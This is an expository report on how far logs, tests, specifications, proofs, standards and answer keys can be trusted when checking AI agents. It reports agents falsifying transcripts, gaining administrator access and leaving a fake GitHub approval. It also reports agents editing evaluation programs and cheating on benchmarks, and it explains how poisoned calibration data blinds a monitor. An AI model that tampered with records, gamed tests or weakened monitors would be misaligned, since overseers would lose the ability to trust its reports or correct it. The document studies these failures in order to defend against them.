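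The agents' reasoning, also included in the transcripts, was one of two other sources available for checking the recorded actions. Agents often described their plans openly in it. They showed little interest in falsifying it, apparently because they didn't expect the grader to read it. An agent that expected the grader to read its reasoning might be less open.

The other source was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Auditors test for completeness in the same way, by starting from one record and looking for matching entries in another. From the sample, the investigators estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had small gaps, so the collection captured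 only a little over 90% of that activity.

The second record may also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages, but had no transcripts from those last days to check.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. A single transcript often ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing the agents' actions too charitably. They noticed no deliberate deception, but were not confident they would have detected any.

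In a technical report on the incident published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR writes that agents did alter outputs "in our actual transcripts", meaning the transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither report says that they do. METR thought that a grader checking how agents got their answers would probably have read transcripts like those the investigators had, in which case the statements conflict.

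The false entries may also have affected no grader or monitor only because none was reading the transcripts. The grader in this test didn't check how agents obtained their answers, and OpenAI says its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running. In that case, OpenAI's statement would be accurate but not very reassuring, since it wouldn't show what a grader that did read the transcripts would have seen. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to identify the logs it meant and compare them with the 96 transcripts.

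The fake approval message that an agent left on GitHub during the UK AI Security Institute's test was also a false record in a real project's review history.

### Article 12 and the draft standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft, written in March 2026, gives the original starting date of August 2026, which an amendment postponed in July.

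Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for or which product contains it, not merely on its being an agent. A model used as a programming assistant might fall outside the rule, but the same model falls within it when it ranks job applicants.

Article 12 lists the purposes the logs must serve, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who must write them. A company could have a system that records events automatically and still be unable to prove that a person approved every email. The wording also doesn't require a second record outside the harness.

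For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the article specifies that logs must identify the reference database the system used, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these logs to find the reference behind a wrong match, but they wouldn't show that the reference was false.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. As of September 2026, an international standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Sharif's format was an individual proposal whose first version was due to expire that month. The IETF's draft on agent authorization requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which protects their integrity but does not ensure that they are complete. Zhao proposes that standards also require each operator to name a second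 log writer, such as a gateway, for every type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

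## Tests, standards and specifications that are wrong or altered

Even a complete and truthful log shows only what an AI agent did. To judge whether the agent did the right thing, a reviewer also needs a statement of what it was supposed to do. People usually start with a *requirement*, such as "fix this bug", and turn it into a *specification* that a person or a program can check. A specification may be a set of software tests, a marking scheme (a *rubric*), a written policy or a statement in formal logic.

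Writing the specification is another enrolment. Each later check compares the agent's work with the specification, not with what its writer intended, so any requirement the specification fails to capture goes unchecked. For example, Zhao's fictional firm wants a person to approve every external email, but its policy P-7 requires approval only for emails with attachments. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email, send it without approval, and still comply with the policy. Rubrics have similar gaps. If a rubric for medical advice gives a point for recommending a doctor, an answer that does nothing else still earns the point.

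A specification can be wrong in two ways. It can pass programs that don't meet the requirement, and it can fail programs that do. The same specification can do both.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

out₁ ≤ out₂ ≤ … ≤ outₙ

A programmer might specify a sorting function by requiring only that neighbouring numbers in the output be in the right order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down.

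The most obvious repairs still leave gaps in the specification. The table shows whether each of five possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] would pass under four versions of the specification.

| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same values | Ordered, each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| [0, 0, 0] | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| [1, 3] | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
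| [1, 1, 3] | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| [1, 3, 3] | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the last version rejects all four wrong outputs. It requires every number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

Another weakness of tests is that they try only some inputs. If [3, 1, 3] were the only test, a function that returned [1, 3, 3] every time would pass even the last version. It is also easy to write a test that wrongly fails a correct function, for example by calling it quick_sort when the instructions didn't specify that name.

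### Agents that can edit their own tests

An agent that can edit a specification can change it instead of looking for a gap in it. Developers of machine learning software often keep the program that measures a model's accuracy in the same folder as the code they want an agent to improve. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what agents do when they can edit that program.

The researchers set three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images, and judging whether sentences are positive or negative. Each run began with a fresh folder containing the training program, the evaluation program and the data. The agent could propose edits to any file. Its instructions were to improve the score, and they did not suggest tampering with anything. The researchers' software then ran the training and evaluation programs, and recorded every edit and the files those programs opened.

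The agent could cheat in two ways, by changing the evaluation program or by letting the training program read the test data. The researchers tried a separate protection against each. They computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation program kept outside the agent's folder, and they blocked access to the test data during training. They also ran a scripted attacker that always tried both ways of cheating, to find out what each protection could stop.

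| Protection | Scripted attacker falsifies the score | Scripted attacker uses test data | Ordinary agents falsify the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Outside copy of the evaluation program | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both language models produced the same rates. The study included 120 runs with the scripted attacker and 240 with ordinary agents for each model and level of protection. The software recorded no attempt by an ordinary agent to use the test data, though it could miss files opened by a separate process.

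The zeros in the last column follow almost directly from the design. An agent could still edit the evaluation program in its folder, but its edits no longer affected the score, so the protection is reliable whatever the agent intends. With ordinary agents, it lengthened the median run by 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two protections together added only about 2%. None of the 960 control runs was falsely flagged as cheating.

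The 50% rate is much less informative, and it is a poor guide to how often current agents tamper. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and already old. The ordinary agents also came in two designs with equal numbers of runs, so both models would show a 50% rate if one design always edited the evaluation program and the other never did.

### Passing without touching the tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for cheating in transcripts of its own evaluations and published examples in late 2025. It used language models to search the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating.

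SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. CAISI ran 498 of its tasks, and five models edited the test files on a few of them. None gained anything, because the grader restores the original tests before marking. But OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks improperly without changing the tests. In one, it was supposed to fix the cause of an occasional failure in a check built into the software, but it disabled the check instead.

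On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through one particular vulnerability. The grader can't detect how the agent does it, only whether the attack has the specified effect, such as making the server stop responding. Several models found other ways to produce the effect, and one overloaded the server with data. As with the sorting function, they satisfied the specification but not the requirement. CAISI has since added a rule that such an attempt counts as a failure. Someone or something has to read the transcripts to enforce this rule, and agents can falsify them.

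Other agents looked up the answers. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software in which the developers had already fixed the bug.

Some of the agents broke no stated rule, but CAISI still counts their solutions as cheating because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. The counts are low, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

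### Tests that were wrong from the start

Restoring the original tests undoes an agent's edits to them but also restores any mistakes in the originals. SWE-bench Verified has many such mistakes, although its makers tried hard to remove them.

Each problem includes a bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug. The tests come from the developers' fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 such problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

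OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

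In one problem with overly strict tests, the developers happened to name a new function get_annotation. The tests load a function by that name, so a correct solution that gives it another name fails before the tests start. In a problem from the second group, the developers' fix dealt with three bugs, and the tests cover all three even though the problem describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up at least 16.4% of all 500, a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Selecting hard problems also affected which flaws the engineers could find. If a test accepts wrong solutions, a model will tend to pass it every time, so the problem is unlikely to be among the 138. The audit therefore provides much more evidence about tests that reject correct solutions than about tests that accept incorrect ones.

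Overly strict tests can also reward knowledge learned in training instead of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from the software's release notes. A model equally good at programming that hadn't learned those notes in training would have failed.

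OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time the flaws included tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

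The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original fix, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Neither audit suggests that anyone planted the flaws. The developers wrote their tests to confirm one fix, and the benchmark's makers later used them to judge any fix. Nobody altered the files, so checking them against a stored hash would not reveal the flaws.

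### What a proof checker certifies

A *formal proof* can cover every possible input, including those left untested. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem holds as written, but someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem the author meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily the two can differ. It takes a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set.) For a function f and a compact set K that isn't empty, the faithful version is:

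there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

The same x has to work for every y, so f reaches its highest value at x. One unfaithful version omits the condition that K isn't empty. It is false, since an empty set contains no x at all, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would probably come to light. Another version swaps the two halves:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

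Now x may depend on y, so choosing x = y always works. The statement is true of any function and has nothing to do with maxima. A checker would accept its one-line proof, and someone who saw only the theorem's name and a "proved" label would believe the software had proved the real theorem.

A mistranslation can also make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) quotes an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately wrong step, which stated that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A translation model called Kimina wrote the step in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement applies to no cases and counts as true in Lean. The empty list satisfied the sorting specification for the same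 reason.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed among the thousands of correct statements in a large project. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, point out that a project can pass Lean's checks even though someone has weakened its central theorem. The theorem may also depend, several steps back, on a line marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### How often formal statements are unfaithful

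Several studies in 2026 measured how often AI translations into formal language change the meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, human reviewers checked a batch of 59 machine-written Lean statements. Lean accepted 53 as well formed, but the reviewers judged six of those (11%) unfaithful. Results are worse for harder mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus report that Lean accepted 89.5% of one agent's graduate-level statements, but only 60.5% of the total were faithful, so roughly a third of the accepted statements were unfaithful.

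Translation errors are most common where the original is itself wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Many of these errors arose because, when Lean rejected a translation, the system revised it until Lean accepted it. For example, if a student left out an operation and multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't fit, the revision corrected the mistake, and Lean accepted a step the student had never written.

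The same thing could happen when an AI system translates its own flawed argument, and better translators may not prevent it. According to Tolmach and Klaus, *FaithformBench* found that every specially trained translator it tested silently corrected errors, and that those that handled correct statements best did so the most.

Formal specifications for software can also be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had language models write specifications for programming-contest problems. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some rejected correct outputs, and some accepted wrong ones, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem didn't allow them. Tolmach and Klaus report that AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

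A specification is especially risky if its writer consults the program that the specification is supposed to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. A minority of the specifications accepted the faulty program. This happened more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. A passport office has the same problem when it compares a renewal photograph morphed from two people's faces with an earlier morph of the same two people.

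For a claim about a program, someone also has to confirm that the formal description matches the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write one for Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep several servers in agreement. Claude supplied what was essentially the description from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code. (Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the measurements come from other researchers.)

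A person who compares each formal statement with its source can catch many of these errors. *M2F* (2026), which describes software for translating whole textbooks and papers into Lean, uses this comparison as its only test of whether a statement is faithful. AI reviewers can save time by helping to sort the statements, but they don't decide, because they may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote them. In the *Beyond Compilation* batch, AI judges approved 46 statements, and the human reviewers agreed on 44. The AI judges' rejections were less reliable. They rejected seven statements that Lean had accepted, and the human reviewers considered three of those faithful.

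### What proofs about 123 libraries cover

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, published proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. The two companies reduced the risk of a mistranslation by having Claude work from the compiled programs instead of a description of them, and take the specifications from existing tests.

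*Fuzz tests* are short programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 such programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition the programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold.) The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.

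The proofs improve on ordinary fuzzing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But they don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the 239 programs never call. They also assume a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory and doing one thing at a time. The same library compiled for a phone with a different type of processor would need another proof.

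The proofs also establish little about whether a library gives the right answers. A sorting function that always returns an empty list never crashes, so it could easily receive a proof of this kind, even if the fuzz test asserted that the output was in order. An older project, the operating system kernel seL4, has a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires, which is a much stronger property. According to Tolmach and Klaus, this took years of expert work on the specification. Even that proof would be misleading if the specification were wrong.

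Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. These bugs can be serious, but they rarely cause the crashes or other failures that automated tools look for. For example, a file server that lets one customer open another's documents might run for years without an error message.

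### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two constants

A standard is a specification that many manufacturers share, so one bad entry can affect all their products. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006 as one of four approved designs. Encryption software uses such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The standard included two constants, P and Q, without explaining how Q was chosen. Both are points on an *elliptic curve*, a type of curve on which points can be added together. Adding s copies of P together gives another point, sP. Computing sP from s and P is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

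The generator keeps a secret number s. In simplified form, it does two things at each step:

output = x(sQ)

next s = x(sP)

Here x takes the horizontal coordinate of a point. An eavesdropper who sees the output learns (nearly) the point sQ but should not be able to use it to compute sP, which gives the next secret number.

Now suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a secret number d and made sure that P = dQ. That person can multiply the point behind the output by d:

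d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number and every later output. For example, using ordinary numbers, if Q = 5, d = 7, P = 35 and s = 12, then sQ = 60, and 7 × 60 = 420 = 12 × 35. Anyone could find d here by dividing 35 by 5, but points on an elliptic curve allow no such shortcut, so only the person who created the constants would know d. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but an eavesdropper can try all 65,536 possibilities and see which one predicts the next output.

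A product that followed the standard perfectly would contain the backdoor too. Testing it against the standard would find nothing wrong, and its constants would match the published ones. Manufacturers who wanted US government certification had to use those constants.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out in 2007 that a number like d could exist, but they couldn't show that anyone had it. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that leaked memos from the US National Security Agency (NSA) appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. By then the security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely used software library.

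The network company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls, but with its own value for Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced this value in Juniper's source code, and the company didn't disclose the unauthorised changes until December 2015. Whoever chose the new Q could have known the matching d and used it to decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper could have detected the change by comparing its code with an earlier version, but the same check wouldn't have worked on the NIST standard, because no earlier version of it contained a safer Q.

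### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

One defence against hidden relationships is to calculate constants from a published *seed* with a hash function. Whoever writes a standard then can't choose a convenient constant and work backwards to a seed. NIST used this method for a set of elliptic curves that it published in 2000. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that certificates for much of the web rely on them.

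The method still lets an authority that knows of a secret weakness affecting a few curves try seeds until the hash produces a weak curve, and then publish only that seed. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models the public's check as a function A. The authority presents a curve E, a point P on it and supporting data S, such as the seed, and the public accepts them if A(E, P, S) = 1. The public can confirm that the seed produces the curve, but not how many other seeds the authority tried first.

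The curves therefore remained under suspicion. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find a sentence that produced them.

In October 2026 Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with a separate program. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after it was started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

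This limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the agency could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that needed about 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many. With a billion options, the agency could have expected to find a weak curve only if at least one in a billion was weak. Public researchers would also have had to miss such a common weakness for more than 25 years. Before anyone knew where the seeds came from, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that this was implausible.

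The generator produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found the rule that excluded the rest. Valsorda allowed for this by counting 16 curves for each starting time.

A published seed for Q could also have removed the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG. If the designers had produced Q by hashing a seed, they would have had no practical way to know d. The standard described how manufacturers could generate their own constants from a seed, but gave no seed for the Q that certified products had to use.

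## False reference answers, labels and calibration data

Many checks on AI systems rely on examples that someone has already marked as right or wrong, or as safe or harmful, rather than on general specifications or standards. Graders compare answers with a stored answer key. Operators set alarm thresholds with *calibration data*, for instance by looking at the scores a monitor gives to cases they believe are harmless. Developers train checkers, such as monitors and grading models, on labelled examples.

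A false entry in an answer key affects the marks for one question, but a few false entries in calibration data can shift a threshold that applies to every case. False training data can change what a checker learns to detect.

### How many stored answers are wrong

*Jais 3* (2026), a paper about an Arabic-centred AI model, cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. Reviewers of newer and harder tests have found many more errors.

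One such test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the questions with help from AI models. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the problems were ambiguous questions or missing information rather than false answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the same test had a stored answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

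FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems written by mathematicians, also contained errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

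Errors like these can make a capable model look weak. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent mistakes, most of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on six physics tests. Only 19 were real model errors. In 194, the question or the stored answer was defective, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

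After the physicists removed 86 defective questions from the 202 in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and regraded the rest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores therefore cover different sets of questions. For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so their review of those tests, like the audits of flawed software tests, could not find errors that raised the model's score.

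Disagreement between models and an answer key is weak evidence that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a check of about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models had chosen the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong for 238 of them and correct for 653, and most of the rest remained uncertain. Because the check covered only disputed questions, the 238 can't be used to calculate an error rate for the whole benchmark.

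Some labels record a preference, so it is harder to define when one is wrong. HH-RLHF is a collection of paired AI answers in which people marked the better one. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 labels in the paper's test set to be errors. At least two of three AI reviewers agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38. The models tested disagreed with the labels on the confirmed errors 73% to 83% of the time, and were marked wrong each time they did.

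### What false answers do to a ranking

Suppose that 5% of a test's stored answers are false, and that an honest system gives the true answer to 90% of the questions. It earns marks only where the key is true, so its score is

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

A second system is equally able but has learned the false answers, perhaps because the test leaked into its training data. It also earns full marks on the false 5%:

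0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 90.5%.

To match that score, an honest system would need to know the true answer to about 95.3% of the questions. (The calculation assumes that the first system's mistakes never happen to match a false answer, and that both systems do equally well on the questions with true keys.)

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that behaves somewhat like the second system. They collected the responses of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the stored answer, so Land and Bikel suspected a false label where stronger models were less likely to match it. GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. People did not check all of these verdicts, so errors that the strong models share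 could have distorted the figure.

One of the models, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the detected false labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It is a *reward model*, which scores other models' answers, often so that developers can train those models to score higher. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel can't tell which from its responses. In either case, its leaderboard score overstates how well it judges answers, and a model trained with it could pick up some of the same errors.

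False labels also spread when developers build a new benchmark from an old one, and correcting the old benchmark would not correct the copies. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

### Judges that know better than the key

A false reference answer may contradict what an AI judge has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested how thirteen judges respond in this situation. The researchers replaced the correct reference answers to questions from four question sets with false ones, then asked the judges to grade answers that matched either the true or the false version.

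In "random swaps", the false answer came from another question and was often absurd. For example, one reference answer gave the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. In "plausible swaps", GPT-5 wrote a more believable false answer, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers (the original answer was volcanoes).

Lee and colleagues count a verdict as correct if it follows the supplied key. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps of the key's answers reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the key from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's agreement fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so GPT-5 is the better judge by this measure.

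That is a sensible measure when the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example because a country has elected a new president since the judge was trained. But when the key is corrupt, a judge that follows it more closely repeats its errors more often. The table shows how four judges marked answers against false keys on SciQ. The last column, calculated from the other two, counts a verdict as correct if it fits the facts.

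| Judge | True answer marked wrong | False answer marked right | Verdicts that fit the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 24.0% | 92.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 64.9% |

When the key was false, none of the four models could be relied on to accept the true answer and reject the false one. GPT-4o usually rejected the false answer, but it usually rejected the true answer too. Under its grading, a system that had learned the false key would have gained little, but an honest system would still have lost most of its marks. Qwen-3-4B-think tended to accept both answers.

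A careful attacker would probably choose plausible false answers, which GPT-4o resisted less than random ones. On SciQ, it accepted 60.5% of the answers that matched a plausible false key, compared with 14.0% of those that matched a random false key. Judges followed a false key almost as reliably as a true one when it matched their mistaken beliefs.

Prompting made the judges follow the supplied reference more closely in some cases and less closely in others. Telling GPT-4o to use only that reference reduced its drop in agreement on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to detect that the reference was false. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 points to 17.8.

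These judges, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5 from August 2025, are no longer current. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) provides newer but less direct evidence. When a judge had both a source article and a reference answer, it appeared to rely mainly on the reference, which led it to object to correct sentences. On a separate set of 500 pairs, a reference answer improved the judge's accuracy. The references were correct, so the experiment doesn't show how the judge would treat a false one. But it suggests that giving a judge the original source may not be enough to stop it from trusting the reference answer.

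### Correct answers missing from the key

An answer key can contain only true answers and still be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested exact-match grading, which requires the stored wording, on 141 answers. It rejected 48 (42%) of the 115 answers that people judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong.

An AI judge that sees only the same list can make the same mistakes. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers from another collection that were correct but had been labelled wrong based on the reference answers. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given facts retrieved for the question scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

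Incomplete keys can also affect which answers a system shows to users. An AI system can state how likely its answer is to be right, and the operator can withhold answers whose probability is below a cut-off. These probabilities are often unreliable, so operators use answers marked right or wrong to choose a rule for adjusting them. They may choose the rule with the lowest *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given to an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

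In one example from the study, the system gave a correct answer with a probability of 1.00, and an adjustment rule lowered this to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so y was 0 instead of 1:

| Label | Squared error at 1.00 | Squared error at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: wrong (y = 0) | 1.000 | 0.518 |
| People: right (y = 1) | 0.000 | 0.078 |

The false label makes the lower probability look better. An operator who adopts the rule and sets the cut-off at 0.8 will withhold this correct answer. Across the 141 answers, the rules chosen with exact match withheld 81 more correct answers and only 11 more wrong ones than the unadjusted probabilities did.

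When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with new questions, the effect was much smaller and compatible with no difference. The damage from an incomplete answer key depends on which answers it mislabels. If two rules give the same probability to an answer, a false label for that answer can't favour either rule.

Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts answers on the reference list and checks other answers against passages from Wikipedia. Its average error on new answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders. It did better because it rejected fewer correct answers, but it also depends on Wikipedia being right.

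### An alarm set with harmful cases

Suppose a company's monitor gives every action by an AI agent a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The company wants to flag 1% of harmless actions, so it scores 1,000 past actions that it believes are harmless and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If the actions really are harmless, the threshold might be 52.

Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 are harmful, with one at each whole score from 80 to 99. The ten highest scores are 90 to 99, so the threshold becomes 90. If later harmful actions have the same spread of scores, the monitor will miss the half that score below 90. The company may not notice, because harmless actions will set off almost no alarms and the monitor will seem more precise.

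More generally, let m be the number of calibration cases above or at the threshold and k the number of harmful cases among them all. If harmful cases always score higher than harmless ones and k is greater than m, the monitor catches only about m/k of similar cases:

| Harmful cases among the 1,000 | Where the threshold falls | Similar harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Among the harmless scores | All |
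| 20 | Middle of the harmful range | 50% |
| 100 | Near the top of the harmful range | 10% |

A stricter limit on false alarms makes the threshold easier to corrupt. A passport office might tune a morph detector on 1,000 old photographs so that it flags only three of them (0.3%). If four of the photographs were undetected morphs with high scores, that would be enough to push the threshold into the morphs' score range.

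Calibration data can also distort an estimate of how often a system fails. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study evaluations in which people label a small set of outputs and an AI judge labels a much larger one. The human labels reveal the judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of acceptable outputs it flags. If the judge flags a share q of all outputs, and θ is the real failure rate, then

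q = FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ, so θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

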